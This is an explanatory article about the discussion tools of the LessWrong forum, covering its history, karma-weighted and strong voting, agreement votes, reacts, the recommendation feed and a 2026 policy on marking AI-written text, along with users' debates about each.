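# LessWrong's discussion tools: karma, agreement voting, reacts, Dialogues and the wiki

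## What is LessWrong, and why does Lightcone build its own discussion tools?

LessWrong is a public online forum where people publish long essays and argue about them in the comments. Its stated purpose is to be a place to learn and apply rationality, meaning the habits of thought that lead to true beliefs and good decisions. The biggest subject is artificial intelligence and its effect on humanity's long-term future, but people also write about topics such as genetic engineering, obesity and US shipping law. Contributors include hobbyists with pseudonyms and people who do AI safety research, independently or at companies such as Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Anyone can sign up, though a moderator reviews a newcomer's first post or comment before it goes live.

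Readers vote posts (essays) and comments up or down. The resulting score is the item's karma, and a user's karma is the total of the votes on everything they write. Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, builds and runs the site. Its site developers, "the team" for short, write the forum software themselves, including the tools for voting, responding and debating.

In 2025 the site had about 4.2 million unique users and 22 million page views, according to Lightcone Infrastructure's fundraising post that December. Google Analytics showed almost twice as many users as in previous years, but Oliver Habryka, who leads the organisation, cautioned in a footnote that AI agents now inflate such counts and that the figures probably overstate the growth about twofold. The site has far fewer regular users. A year earlier, Habryka guessed that it had 3,000 to 30,000 active users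 by the usual standards of social networks.

### Decline and relaunch

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, founded LessWrong in 2009. His essays on reasoning, known as the Sequences, were its first core material. In a history of the site on the funding site Manifund, Habryka wrote that Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute stopped maintaining LessWrong around 2012. He described it as "basically dead" by 2016, with about a quarter of its peak activity, and blamed the decline on outdated forum software and a lack of dedicated moderators.

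Contributors to the wiki of the EA Forum, a separate site for the effective altruism movement, instead explain LessWrong's decline by the loss of its main writers. Around 2013 Yudkowsky turned mainly to fan fiction, and Scott Alexander, another regular contributor, started his own blog. Better software cannot bring back a star author, and Alexander himself doubted in 2017 that the revival projects then under way would work. He thought Yudkowsky had made decision theory, self-help and metaphysics feel like one subject, and that nobody else could. Habryka accepted much of this, but thought the root problem was simply that no one had had the mandate, money and motivation to stop the site from decaying.

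The old code was an obstacle. It was a copy of Reddit's code from about 2009, and almost every developer who tried to contribute to it gave up, according to *Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0*, the 2017 announcement of a closed test version. Habryka and Ben Pace worked on the new site full-time, and Matthew Graves part-time. An open test began on 20 September 2017, according to the EA Forum's notes on the site's history. In March 2018 the team asked established users to vote on moving the new site to the LessWrong.com address.

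Lightcone Infrastructure reported in its 2024 fundraising post that by late that year most measures of activity were four to five times higher than in 2017, and about twice as high as the old site's peak. Many of them had peaked in 2023, when the launch of ChatGPT drew a burst of attention to AI. The team had also published its code, and the EA Forum has run on it since 2019. The team took the name Lightcone Infrastructure in autumn 2021 and now also runs Lighthaven, a conference campus in Berkeley.

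The main discussion tools date from these years:

- 2017: votes that count for more when the voter has more karma, joined in 2018 by a deliberate, heavier "strong vote"
- 2020: tags, which are topic labels whose pages double as a wiki
- 2022: agreement votes, a second vote on a comment that records whether the reader agrees with it
- 2023: reacts, which are labelled icons such as "That's a crux", and Dialogues, written exchanges between a few invited people
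- 2025: the import into the wiki of articles from Arbital, an earlier site for explaining technical ideas

### What the tools are for

The team usually gives intellectual progress as its reason for building its own tools. In *Intellectual Progress via LessWrong*, Ruby, a team member, calls it a core goal of the rebuilt site but leaves open whether the site is achieving it. Elsewhere, Ruby lists truth, existential risk and the far future among the concerns that drive the team's choices. In the 2024 post, Habryka defined intellectual progress as either finding short, independently checkable descriptions of phenomena that lacked a good explanation or restating ideas more clearly than anyone had before.

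That goal calls for different software from a social network's. At the relaunch, Habryka complained that he could read an excellent discussion on Facebook and forget it within a week, with no title to remember it by and no easy way to link to it. In physics, results move from journals into textbooks, so each generation starts from what the last one settled. The Sequences served as LessWrong's textbook, but they were ageing and the site had no procedure for adding to them. Habryka wanted good posts to enter a shared canon, parts of which later writers could overturn.

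The other half of the problem was sorting. A forum that counts every vote equally will favour whatever pleases the most people, so the team wanted users with a record of good contributions to have more say over what others saw. It also discouraged political argument, and told authors that a piece meant mainly to rally people to action probably belonged somewhere else. The team has little to gain financially from page views for their own sake. Habryka estimated in 2024 that advertising would bring in about $40,000 a year, against running costs of more than $1 million, and donors pay the difference.

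Even so, in a comment that Lightcone Infrastructure quoted in December 2025, one user complained that authors had begun to cater to the "lowest-common-LessWrong-denominator", citing the most popular posts of that September as evidence. The user thought posts had since recovered and credited a month-long writing residency at Lighthaven, without mentioning any change to the voting system.

In *Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0*, the founders of the new site ranked culture and social incentives far above any feature. They argued only that some properties of a platform make good norms possible or rule them out. Their example was Twitter, whose 140-character limit at the time made reasoned argument almost impossible.

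### How the team chooses features

In 2017 the team promised to experiment with page designs and types of content, and to give users' comments and votes heavy weight in deciding what to build next. In the discussion under the announcement, Habryka suggested extra vote types with labels such as "needs clarification", and a user proposed a way to mark a comment as a crux, the point a disagreement depends on. Another user objected that public badges and anonymous votes should stay entirely separate. Reacts, which arrived six years later, are public and separate from karma. The team tried agreement votes and reacts on single threads before offering each more widely.

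User interviews have also led the team away from software. Around 2021, interviewees said more and more often that they lacked collaborators and high-quality feedback. Lightcone Infrastructure judged that these problems were bigger obstacles than any a new website feature could remove, which was part of the case for Lighthaven.

Every new tool also takes up space on the page and some of the reader's attention. In the comments on the 2024 appeal, a researcher who used the site daily worried about how fast the team was shipping features and was not convinced that they did more good than harm. The researcher wrote that the interface was getting busier, while most readers would want as few distractions as possible. This raises the question of whether donors could pay for the existing site without paying for more features.

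Habryka said no to unbundling because the same small staff worked on everything, and he defended continued development. The old LessWrong had withered even with its servers running and its bugs fixed, partly because it missed the move to mobile phones. Habryka expected the new site to die slowly within three or four years if development slowed greatly. In response to the complaint about clutter, he posted screenshots of the same kind of page a year apart, and the newer one was cleaner. They made the researcher "significantly more optimistic" about spending on the site, though some doubts remained about three additions: the visible footnotes, an AI-written glossary and, to a lesser extent, the reacts. The screenshots are fairly good evidence against the complaint about clutter, but they don't show that any given feature improves a discussion.

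### A worked case: the 2026 editor and AI-written text

The design of the editor that the team released in 2026 follows unusually directly from a stated reason. The site had been receiving many machine-written submissions. Lightcone Infrastructure reported at the end of 2025 that new content had more than tripled and that much of it broke the site's rules on AI writing. Those rules told authors to avoid the stereotyped style of an AI assistant, which in practice amounted to a ban. The team admitted that it had enforced the ban mostly consistently on newcomers but "very inconsistently" on established users.

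The new policy is based on the idea that a post is its author's testimony. It is a bad outcome if a reader asks why the author is so confident of a claim and the author has to reply that an AI wrote the sentence and that the claim looks doubtful on rereading. AI editing carries the same risk, because a model may change the meaning by swapping a word or adding a qualifier, and authors tend to miss such changes.

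So AI output must now go into a marked block, with the name of the model at the top. Authors may use AI to find facts and develop arguments, and may include these in the ordinary text if they write the sentences themselves. Phrasing borrowed from the model counts as AI output. The model may make a few scattered line edits to this text but may not rewrite several sentences in a row. Detection software scores each post and automatically rejects those above a threshold. The team lowered this threshold and extended it to established users. The same release lets an author open a draft to an AI assistant, which can comment on it, edit it and insert marked blocks. The team objects to unmarked AI prose but evidently expects authors to keep using AI.

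The block exists to show readers whose words they are reading, but it did this poorly, and users complained immediately. It differed from the surrounding text mainly by its sans-serif typeface, and several users said they could barely see the difference. Some thought the AI had written only the opening lines, when it had written the whole passage. A user who followed the site through a feed reader got no visual cue at all.

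Others disliked the rule itself. One researcher, who dictated rough drafts, had Google's Gemini turn them into prose in the researcher's own style, and then edited the result, asked whether several popular posts would now need the label. The researcher suggested a tag with degrees of AI involvement. The team replied that those posts were fine, but that a "50% AI written" tag would miss the point, because readers still could not tell which reported experiences a person had actually had. Another user, two-thirds of the way through a long series that Claude had cleaned up from dictation, also protested, but later reread the transcripts, found them "basically useless", and began rewriting everything by hand. This is one person's experience, and the user mostly blamed the thin dictation, but the policy is based on the assumption that authors will make this kind of misjudgement.

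One moderator disagreed from the opposite direction, and thought that giving AI a significant part in the writing process was a mistake for more than 75% of users and that the site should push people away from it. The moderator worried less about false first-person statements than about the effect on the site's culture. An author who publishes a sentence implicitly vouches that it is interesting and worth a place in the conversation, and the moderator feared what would happen if that stopped being true.

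### Evidence about the site as a whole

Habryka has said he does not know whether any of this makes people reason better. In both the 2024 and 2025 appeals, he wrote that the team had tried many things to keep LessWrong from damaging its users' judgement, as he thinks Twitter and some Reddit communities do, and that it is "hard to tell" how far it had succeeded. The site has its own flame wars and tribal dynamics. He offered its early attention to AI, cryptocurrency, the replication crisis in science and COVID as an imperfect proxy. It is a weak measure of reasoning, because a forum can notice important subjects early and still argue about them badly. Habryka also listed misses, including a belief that neural networks were unpromising.

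The more systematic evidence comes from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. In 2020 and 2023 it asked people it thought were doing promising work on global catastrophic risks what had helped them get there. About 200 people answered the first survey and 350 the second. From the 2020 answers, the funder calculated a cost per unit of impact, weighting each answer by how valuable it expected the person's work to be. The cost was $46 for LessWrong, compared with $9 for a summer programme called SPARC and $88 for the careers charity 80,000 Hours. In 2023, when respondents picked the four influences that mattered most to them, about 40 chose LessWrong (not counting Yudkowsky's writing), 45 chose Yudkowsky's writing and 125 chose 80,000 Hours. Habryka divided such counts by budgets and got 6.8 mentions per million dollars for Lightcone and 6.4 for 80,000 Hours, though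 he called the calculation an abuse of numbers.

Eli Rose, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, thought the surveys were good evidence that the site had shaped careers in AI safety, but described their limits in a comment that Lightcone Infrastructure reprinted. Both surveys were by invitation, and people were in the sample because something had gone right for them, so anyone LessWrong had harmed or driven off would rarely appear. The answers also don't show whether the same conversations would have gone as well elsewhere. A critic quoted in the same post pressed that point, arguing that the site's growth may be worth little if writers post there instead of starting strong blogs of their own.

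The surveys also measure the site as a whole rather than any single tool. The first predates agreement votes, reacts and Dialogues. The second covers 2020 to early 2023, so it includes less than a year of agreement voting and ends before reacts and Dialogues began. Rose had a sense that thoughtful interface design can improve online discussion, and that LessWrong was very thoughtful about it, but offered this as a personal impression, separate from the survey results.

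## How does karma work, and why do some votes count for more?

LessWrong users can give a post or comment a normal vote or a strong vote. Clicking the up or down arrow once gives a normal vote. Clicking and holding the arrow, or tapping it twice on a phone, gives a strong vote, which counts for more unless the voter is very new. LessWrong asks users to vote up what they want to see more of and down what they want to see less of, and to judge the post or comment rather than its author.

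A vote changes the item's score by the vote's strength, and the score affects how many people see the item. By default, the highest-scoring comments appear first. In the main list, posts rank higher the more karma they have and lower as they age, under a formula borrowed from the technology forum Hacker News. A vote also changes the author's karma, which in time changes the strength of the author's own votes. Users also need 50 karma to moderate the comments on their personal blog posts, and 2,000 to do so on their front-page posts.

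The software also gives each new comment a normal upvote and each new post a strong upvote on the author's behalf. These votes count towards the item's score but not the author's karma. A newcomer's post therefore starts at 1, and a post by someone with 10,000 karma starts at 9.

### How strong is each vote?

The table follows LessWrong's *Vote strength* as it stood in November 2025.

| Voter's karma | Normal vote | Strong vote |
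|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 250 | 1 | 4 |
| 500 | 1 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 2,500 | 2 | 7 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 2 | 11 |
| 75,000 | 2 | 12 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 175,000 | 2 | 14 |
| 250,000 | 2 | 15 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

The values match an April 2025 version by jimrandomh and others, and the EA Forum's *Vote strength* page has the same numbers.

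Between 100 and 50,000 karma, the scale is close to logarithmic, so a user has to multiply their karma by 2 or 2.5 to gain a point of voting power. The fit is worse outside that range. A new user gains one point by going from 10 karma to 100, while going from 50,000 to 100,000 brings two. The team had tried logarithmic formulas, disliked the results, and picked numbers that felt right. When a user later remarked that the scale was not quite logarithmic, the developer who wrote it agreed, called the steps between 11 and 13 points "quite non-logarithmic", and could not remember the reason for them.

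Suppose a newcomer posts a comment, which starts at +1 because of the author's automatic vote. Five new users give it normal upvotes, raising it to 6, and then a user with 10,000 karma gives it a strong downvote worth 9 points. The comment's score is now 1 + 5 − 9 = −3, though six of the seven votes were positive. Its author loses 4 karma, because the automatic vote doesn't count towards karma. Strong upvotes from the five new users wouldn't change the score, since a strong vote from someone with no karma is also worth 1. A normal downvote from the experienced user would have subtracted 2 points, leaving the comment at 4.

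### From one kind of vote to two

When the new site opened in 2017, users with more karma had heavier votes and could not cast lighter ones. This was a particular problem for downvotes. One team member wanted to hold a newcomer's weak comment at 0, which felt "more like an awkward silence than a slap in the face", but could not do so with a vote fixed at 6 points.

The team considered letting people choose any number of points up to their maximum, but thought this was too fine a decision to ask for with every vote. In 2018 it tried two vote strengths instead, normal and strong, first on a test server and then on the live site. Normal votes were worth 1 to 3 points and strong votes 1 to about 15.

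At first, LessWrong automatically gave each new post and comment a strong upvote from its author. A user objected that most comments get few votes, so a comment's score typically depended more on who wrote it than on what others thought of it. On 1 July 2018 the team changed the automatic vote on comments to a normal upvote, according to *LW Update 2018-07-01* (2018). The team also planned to make a person's strong votes weaker the more they used them, but the published rules of 2025 don't include this.

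In February 2020 the team cut the largest normal vote from 3 points to 2. Users had received the 3-point vote at 25,000 karma. During the trial, one team member had leaned towards 1 point for everybody, while Habryka thought it important that even the normal votes of people who knew the site's culture should count for more.

### Why weight votes at all?

During the trial, one user said they mainly wanted to know how many people had liked a post. A team member replied that this was the number the team least wanted authors to maximise, because doing so leads them to write clickbait, tribal or merely unobjectionable posts, as on much of the internet. The team wanted to reward writing that thoughtful people consider very good, even if those people are few.

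Vote weights also protect the site from sudden crowds. On Reddit, the most popular posts in a specialist community are often those that reached the general front page and drew votes from outsiders. A developer who had worked on LessWrong's weights said they made scores more stable. The developer thought the weights were the most helpful thing they had built for the site, though the system was "still pretty messy".

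Both arguments assume that karma measures judgement, but it does so only roughly. People are more reluctant to downvote than to upvote, so a user can gain karma just by being active. In *LW Update 2018-07-01*, a team member worried that superficial criticism had become a reliable way to gain karma, and suggested that a downvote should subtract two or three times its face value from the author's total karma. Several users objected. One had almost not joined because the community seemed cold, and expected the change to drive newcomers away. *Please don't vote brigade*, an EA Forum discussion, notes that someone who has written dozens of mediocre comments may have far more voting power than someone who has written a few excellent posts, and that karma earned by writing about existential risk gives a user's votes on global health extra weight.

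### Do insiders entrench their views?

The broadest criticism came from a user who called weighted voting a "catastrophic failure in progress". The user's concern was common knowledge, meaning what everyone knows that everyone else knows. If well-known users' votes push one another's work to the top of every page, readers come to assume that everyone else considers these authors right, even though each reader may remember that a famous author can be wrong. That assumption makes dissent harder. Hiding the scores doesn't help a reader much, because other people still see them.

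One defender replied with a list of writers who had arrived as unknowns and gone on to shape the site, including the AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Daniel Kokotajlo. The defender called the weights "a strong bet" on the existing culture being healthy and thought the bet was going fairly well. Another reply was that social influence alone doesn't settle the matter, and that the critic also had to show that high-karma users judge worse than others or drown out valuable outsiders, but had shown neither.

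The list is decent evidence that newcomers can rise, but it can't show who gave up, and the people who could best describe that have mostly left. One participant, who believed they had been the first to propose weighted voting on LessWrong, now agreed that entrenchment was a big downside, though not necessarily a decisive one. They would experiment with having no votes at all if they started a forum again.

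How much voting power compounds depends on how steeply vote weight rises with karma. A commenter on the EA Forum imagined two factions, with 67 and 33 members, who upvote only their own side. The larger faction's comments start with about twice the karma. If vote weight rose in proportion to karma, its members' votes would soon be worth twice as much, so their comments would get four times the karma, then eight, then sixteen. LessWrong's scale nearly stops this because vote weight rises much more slowly than karma. If members of the smaller faction have 5,000 karma and those of the larger have 10,000, their strong votes are worth 8 and 9 points. The ratio between the factions' comments rises from 2 to 2 × 9/8 = 2.25 and stays there, because a 10-point vote requires 25,000 karma. The majority still wins every vote, as it would without weights, but the weights add little to its advantage. The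 scale does less to limit the gap between a veteran and a complete newcomer, which is 9 to 1 in the earlier example.

### What strong votes do to the people who cast them

The team relied on good faith and the small nuisance of holding down a button to keep strong votes rare. During the trial, users noticed that a person who ignores the unwritten limit gains more influence than those who respect it. *Eliminate or Adjust Strong Upvotes to Improve the Forum* makes the same complaint about the EA Forum and reports finding no obvious guidelines there on when to use a strong vote. The team was unwilling to punish overuse. A team member argued that votes should be independent judgements that nobody has to justify, and that any punishment would mean discussing people's voting in public.

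Some users whose votes carry more weight say they use strong votes sparingly. One whose strong vote was worth 10 points rarely used it on comments, because most comments scored between 0 and 10 and the effect felt huge. Another had stopped using strong votes because they considered it unethical to exaggerate their own voice, but expected to resume if enough other people seemed to be using them. A developer disagreed, arguing that other users had granted that extra power through their votes and that using it as intended was good.

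The most detailed account comes from a user who reported, in the discussion on LessWrong's page about vote strength, on six weeks of their own voting. They had given strong votes to at most 1 or 2% of comments and 5 to 25% of posts, and had cast one strong downvote, on a political post. But they also said that they often use strong votes in community controversies, and that none had come up in those six weeks. If others behave the same way, people use strong votes sparingly when little is at stake but often in the disputes where a distorted score does the most harm.

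Habryka made a similar complaint in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* (August 2025). He wrote that voting fails when a small group dominates it without wider support and nobody can tell. Authors then get a false picture of what the site's users think of their work. He was objecting to anonymity more than to vote weights, but weights make it easier for a small group to dominate.

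Heavy votes are not very anonymous. If a score jumps by 13, the voter probably has between 100,000 and 175,000 karma, and few people do. During the trial, a user with a heavy vote found this so uncomfortable that the extra power felt like a disadvantage, and suggested capping strong votes at about 5. The team considered adding random noise to scores, attaching names to strong votes, and making all votes public. One team member said that in the first two weeks they had generally not been able to tell who was voting on what, but the user still felt watched.

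A weighted total also hides how many people approve. The team tested a display that broke the votes down by type, but the developer who tried it had "a bad experience" whenever downvotes appeared. The team settled on showing the score and the total number of votes. This helps only a little, since the newcomer's comment in the example would show a score of −3 from seven votes, the same as if two newcomers had voted for it and five against.

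Some voters make the total even harder to interpret by voting to move a comment towards the score they think it deserves. If they think it deserves 10 points and it has 18, for example, they downvote it. One critic compared this to defecting in a cooperation game, since it makes the collective estimate less accurate. Others replied that a plain sum of votes measures quality multiplied by readership, so a decent comment seen by thousands scores higher than an excellent one seen by fifty. Voting towards a target partly corrects for this, and the critic came to think that such votes might carry more information. A downvote may therefore mean that the voter finds the score too high, not that the comment is bad, but the author loses karma either way.

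### The EA Forum's poll

The EA Forum inherited weighted voting along with LessWrong's software. In April 2025, Howard (2025) asked its users in *Poll* to mark on a line from "disagree" to "agree" whether vote power should scale with karma. Howard worried that people with popular opinions earn karma, which gives them more power to promote those opinions. More than 60 people took part. Of the twelve whose positions appeared beside their comments, nine leaned towards agreeing and three towards disagreeing.

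Supporters said that high-karma users have better taste and that weighting votes helps keep moderation manageable. One critic replied that volunteers moderate Reddit's Excel community, which is about three times as active as the forum. Several people, including some who agreed with scaling, wanted a gentler scale or a cap. One proposed that voting power stop growing at 1,000 karma.

One commenter on Howard's poll showed how a minority could bury a comment. Three strong downvotes worth 9, 8 and 7 points outweigh nine normal upvotes worth 2 points each, leaving the comment at −6. The commenter suggested that, when deciding whether to hide something, the site should count no more than a third of the votes on either side as strong. The downvotes would then be worth 9, 2 and 2, and the comment would be at +5. The site could still use the full weights to rank good work, but it would be harder for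 a few people to suppress something that most voters like.

The poll is weak evidence that weighted voting works, because its respondents had stayed on a forum that uses it. One opponent pointed out that people who are put off by the system mostly leave.

### Weighting votes by trust

Habryka's early plans for the new site included a more ambitious scheme called eigenkarma, inspired by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's idea of "eigendemocracy". A user's weight would depend on upvotes from trustworthy users, whose trustworthiness would depend on upvotes in turn. This sounds circular, but it has a standard mathematical solution. If $v_{ij}$ is the number of upvotes that user $j$ has given user $i$, the trust scores $t$ satisfy

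$$t_i = \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_j v_{ij}\,t_j$$

where $\lambda$ is a scaling constant. The scores form an eigenvector of the table of votes, hence the name. An EA Forum developer has described the existing karma system as an approximation to this, with one set of weights for everybody.

In early 2023 volunteers tested EigenKarma, a personal version of karma, on Discord and in a few small communities. When a user upvotes someone, the software counts that as trust and extends a little of it to the people that person has upvoted. Each reader sees scores calculated from their own network of trust, and there is no global score. Fake accounts can't raise a post's score for a reader whose network includes none of them.

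Critics of EigenKarma feared that rival groups would stop seeing each other's work, and that newcomers whom nobody trusted yet would stay invisible. Another commenter thought the scores would not create such bubbles if they only appeared beside usernames and filtered nothing. There was also a privacy problem, because someone could open a blank account, upvote one person and see roughly whom that person trusted. The design also treats an upvote as trust in someone's judgement, so a reader who upvotes a single good comment by someone whose taste they think is terrible also slightly raises the weight given to that person's judgement.

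### The frontpage feed

Until 2024, LessWrong chose posts for the front page mainly by karma and age. That made the effect of a vote predictable, but new visitors saw almost no posts older than a week or two. In June 2024 the team began filling half of the default list for logged-in users with personal recommendations, as it explained in *Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users*. In early tests, people clicked on 20 to 30% more posts, but only because the software had picked the most clickbait titles. Votes didn't improve its choices, because people seldom voted and voted on clickbait at least as much as on other posts. The team instead added variety by requiring half the recommendations to be more than a year old, which reduced clicks.

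A second change affected new comments, which the front page used to show in order of time in a section called Recent Discussion. Ruby (2025), in *LessWrong Feed [new, now in beta]*, announced a replacement that mixes comments, posts, short notes and wiki pages in one scrolling stream. The first version drew items partly at random from these sources, in proportions that users could adjust with sliders. By the general release later that year, Ruby was working on a version that scores every item on one scale. Readers can also switch to a chronological feed of the people they follow.

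Ruby was wary of the feed format, which on other sites trains people to abandon anything that doesn't reward them quickly. LessWrong's donors like to see activity rise, and Ruby admitted to wanting credit for a successful feature. The proposed safeguard was to judge the feed by how much substantial reading it led to, and perhaps to ask users whether they regretted the time they spent on it.

Some readers disliked the new feed. One missed the old section because it was varied, fresh and complete, and felt manipulated by an algorithmic selection. Another saw more drama than before and wanted all the randomness removed. In Lightcone Infrastructure's December 2025 appeal, Habryka conceded some of this, calling the algorithm "kind of janky" and saying that it showed him too many old posts and too little recent discussion. He also had no good answer yet for how to display deeply nested comments.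 But he considered the feed a lot better than Recent Discussion, which he had found failed to show him what he wanted even though he reads the site for about two hours a day.

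## What do agreement votes and reacts tell readers that karma does not?

A karma score combines whether readers want more comments like this one with whether they think it is right. Around 2019 Habryka described often wanting to upvote a comment to encourage its author, but also to downvote it because its argument had an important flaw that might mislead other readers. He thought many people upvoted what they agreed with, which favours arguments for what readers already believe. In his view, the most valuable comments were likely to be rigorous arguments for unpopular positions.

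He discussed two remedies, a second vote for agreement and a set of labelled reactions. He expected that the whole idea would probably be too complicated to be worth building, but the team later built both.

### The trials of 2021 and 2022

The team first tried the second vote in 2021, in the comments on "Occupational Infohazards", a post that discussed suicides and psychosis among named people. One user thought this was an inappropriate place for an experiment. The team replied that it had asked the post's author first and wanted to try other voting systems on threads like this one because such threads tended to go badly under the existing system.

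Readers gave one vote for their overall feeling about a comment and another for whether they agreed with it. One user tried to get the least natural combination, agreement and a downvote, by posting a comment that only praised Yudkowsky, and readers voted that way. Other comments were harder to vote on. If someone reports that they expected the two buttons to be the other way round, an agreement vote could mean "I believe you" or "so did I".

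In January 2022 the team tried a more elaborate voting system in an open thread, a page for general conversation. Besides the overall vote, readers could rate a comment on four scales: its truth, its clarity, whether it hit the mark, and whether its writer was seeking truth or conflict. They could also add a few emoji. The designer wanted the system to shape the site's culture by showing even people who rarely voted what the team thought made a good comment.

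It required a lot of effort from voters. One user counted nine times as many things to decide about each comment as before and felt inclined not to bother. Another expected to write fewer but better comments, because it is easy to write something good overall but hard to do well on every scale. The team chose the simpler two-vote system, tried it on more than 15 threads, and turned it on for all new comment threads in June 2022.

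### How agreement votes work

Readers can cast agreement votes on comments but not on posts. These votes can be normal or strong and have the same weights as karma votes, but they don't change the author's karma or the comment's place on the page. Ben Pace, who announced the launch, thought the trials had helped people communicate about what was true and had helped good comments get appreciation even when many users disagreed with them.

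Suppose a comment's author and all but one of its voters have less than 1,000 karma, so their normal votes are worth 1 point each. Four people cast normal upvotes. Three cast normal disagreement votes, and a user with 5,000 karma casts a strong one, worth 8 points. The comment's karma is 1 + 4 = 5, counting the author's automatic vote, and its agreement score is −3 − 8 = −11. The author still gains 4 karma. If the four who disagreed had downvoted with the same strength instead, the comment's karma would have been −6.

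Readers could easily think the −11 came from eleven people, though one person's vote accounts for eight of the points. GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, avoids this confusion by showing the number of people on each side, here 0:4, and gives the weighted total only when the reader hovers over the ratio. An EA Forum post, *The forum should test agree/disagreevotes only counting for…*, suggested testing a system in which every agreement vote counts as plus or minus one, with no strong votes. Weighted votes let readers compare the agreement score directly with karma, but the ratio better shows how widely people share an opinion.

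### What users objected to

The most persistent critic had wanted a vote on whether a comment was true, and thought "agree" would measure only how much a writer resembled everyone else. A team member replied that agreeing with a claim and thinking it true were much the same, and offered to put a question about truth in the button's hover text. Another user gave an example where the two differ. If someone writes "I see a parrot", a reader who disagrees may mean only that they don't see one themselves, while a reader who calls the statement false is saying the writer is mistaken. The distinction mostly disappears for claims about the world, but LessWrong comments contain many personal reports and preferences.

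A single number also can't show which of a long comment's many claims readers reject. In the launch discussion, one user tried posting a comment's main claims as separate replies so that people could vote on each. *"Two-factor" voting ("two dimensional": karma, agreement) for EA forum?* (david_reinstein, 2022) raises the possibility of letting a post's author choose a central claim for people to vote on. But the votes could then mislead readers. One user pointed out that if Yudkowsky had chosen "there is at least a 50% chance of extinction risk from AGI" as the central claim of his post on the dangers of advanced AI, many people would have agreed with it. At first glance they would have seemed to endorse the whole post, which makes stronger and more detailed claims.

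Some users thought agreement should affect ranking. One had always voted by multiplying how glad they were that a comment existed by how much they agreed with it, because they would rather recommend a comment they thought was right. A team member accepted that this made sense in question threads, where readers just want the answer, but preferred to reward new and surprising information in open-ended discussions. The team member also expected people to upvote correct answers anyway. Someone also suggested letting each author set how much agreement counted in the comments on their post.

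Others disliked having to make a second decision on every comment, and one user planned to ignore the new button. The critic who wanted a vote on truth proposed a single control with four directions, one for each combination of good or bad and true or false. With two vote strengths in each direction and a neutral setting, it would have 9 positions (4 × 2 + 1), compared with 25 (5 × 5) for two separate votes. But it would force everyone to judge quality and truth together. Separate votes let a reader upvote an expert's explanation of an unfamiliar subject without judging whether it is correct.

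The same critic also found the agreement score demoralising. When one of their comments stood at +8 karma and −9 agreement, they felt an urge never to comment on LessWrong again, which ordinary downvotes had not made them feel. Other users react in the opposite way. One deletes comments that get heavily downvoted, because they take the downvotes as social rejection, but leaves up comments that many people disagree with. Another is happy to see disagreement on a comment that people have upvoted. Agreement voting probably makes dissent easier for people like these two, but it does little to help writers who take any negative score as a rebuke.

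### Do the two scores come apart?

The EA Forum adopted agreement votes about two months after LessWrong. Its developers had planned to test them first on posts whose authors opted in, but this went slowly, and they felt they were wasting a good tool. One user commented on the announcement that they could not imagine strongly disagreeing with a comment and still wanting more people to see it. Readers upvoted this comment and voted to disagree with it. The user enjoyed the irony but maintained that their own karma and agreement votes would nearly always match.

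There seems to be no published analysis of how closely karma and agreement scores correlate on LessWrong. For the EA Forum, *Overall karma vs agreement karma*, a survey of the highest- and lowest-scoring comments of 2022, reported a "strong relationship" between the two. People may still upvote what they agree with, or true comments may tend to be both useful and easy to agree with. A third explanation, which one commenter thought mattered most, is that popular threads have more readers, so their comments collect more votes of both kinds. The totals would then rise together even if every voter judged the two separately. Comparing the share of positive votes on each scale would remove most of this effect.

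One reader of the survey noticed that the comments with the highest agreement all defended someone or something against criticism, usually the leaders of the effective altruism movement or their decisions. Some readers may therefore cast agreement votes more to show solidarity than to judge facts. The agreement score is most informative when it differs from karma. One EA Forum user asked for a way to search for comments with high karma and strong disagreement, because they thought these were the most likely to contain good arguments they hadn't seen before.

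### From votes to reacts

Unlike an agreement score, reacts can show who disagreed and why, because each has a label and the names of the people who chose it. In *FB/Discord Style Reacts* (2019), a team member argued for them on the grounds that people will always want to cheer for their side and reward jokes, so the easiest and most satisfying button to press should be one that doesn't affect sorting or anyone's karma.

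Reacts would also make feedback easier to give. An unexplained downvote is unpleasant to receive, but the author expected most people to stop giving feedback if the site required reasons. A react such as "this seemed a bit confused" takes one click and doesn't commit the reader to defending the criticism in a long exchange. The author wanted votes to stay anonymous but reacts to show who left them, because someone developing a complicated idea needs to know which of the people they trust have understood and accepted it.

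One opponent predicted that reacts would make LessWrong more toxic, and that attaching names to them would make this worse. This user avoided reacts on social media partly so that nobody could read meaning into a missing one. Another user, who knew reacts from Slack and Discord, had rarely seen anyone read meaning into a missing react. The proposal's author compared reacts to the small signs of gratitude, confusion or annoyance that people give in conversation, and said these are sometimes stressful but mostly useful.

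The team tried reacts in an open thread in spring 2023. The developer who introduced them argued that authors on LessWrong thought their work was less welcome than it was, because readers who liked something tended to upvote it silently while readers who disliked it wrote comments. Seeing the names of a few readers who approved might correct that impression. Users could add an "anti-react" to dispute someone else's react, and if a react had at least as many opponents as supporters, its icon was hidden unless the reader hovered over the list. One user found anti-reacts confusing, because opposing the react "Concrete" means that somebody else was wrong to call the comment concrete, not that the comment is vague.

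Another user dreaded getting the feedback and compared the feature to leaving wine on a recovering alcoholic's nightstand. They expected criticism from named people to be hard to ignore, and praise to be almost as bad because they already struggled not to keep checking their scores.

The team then quickly expanded the trial from selected discussions to half of new posts, and later to all of them, with authors free to opt out (*Reacts now enabled on 100% of posts, though still just experimenting*).

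### Marking a passage

In early June 2023 the team added inline reacts, which attach to a chosen passage in a comment. When a comment makes several claims, a reader can mark one sentence as a crux and another as wrong. In the first version, the reader hovered over some text, clicked a button that appeared to the right and picked an icon. Hovering over the comment then showed a dotted underline beneath the passage, and hovering over the icon at the bottom highlighted the passage in green. On a long comment, the icon and the passage might not fit on the screen together. More recently, according to a user in *LW reacts pack for Discord Slack etc*, readers open the palette of reacts by highlighting text and clicking an emoji button.

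The palette now has about 60 reacts. They fall roughly into these groups:

| Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|
| Agreement and probability | "Agreed", "Disagree", and nine steps from "Less than 1% likely" to "99+% likely" |
| Assessing an argument | "That's a crux", "Strong Argument", "Misunderstands position?" |
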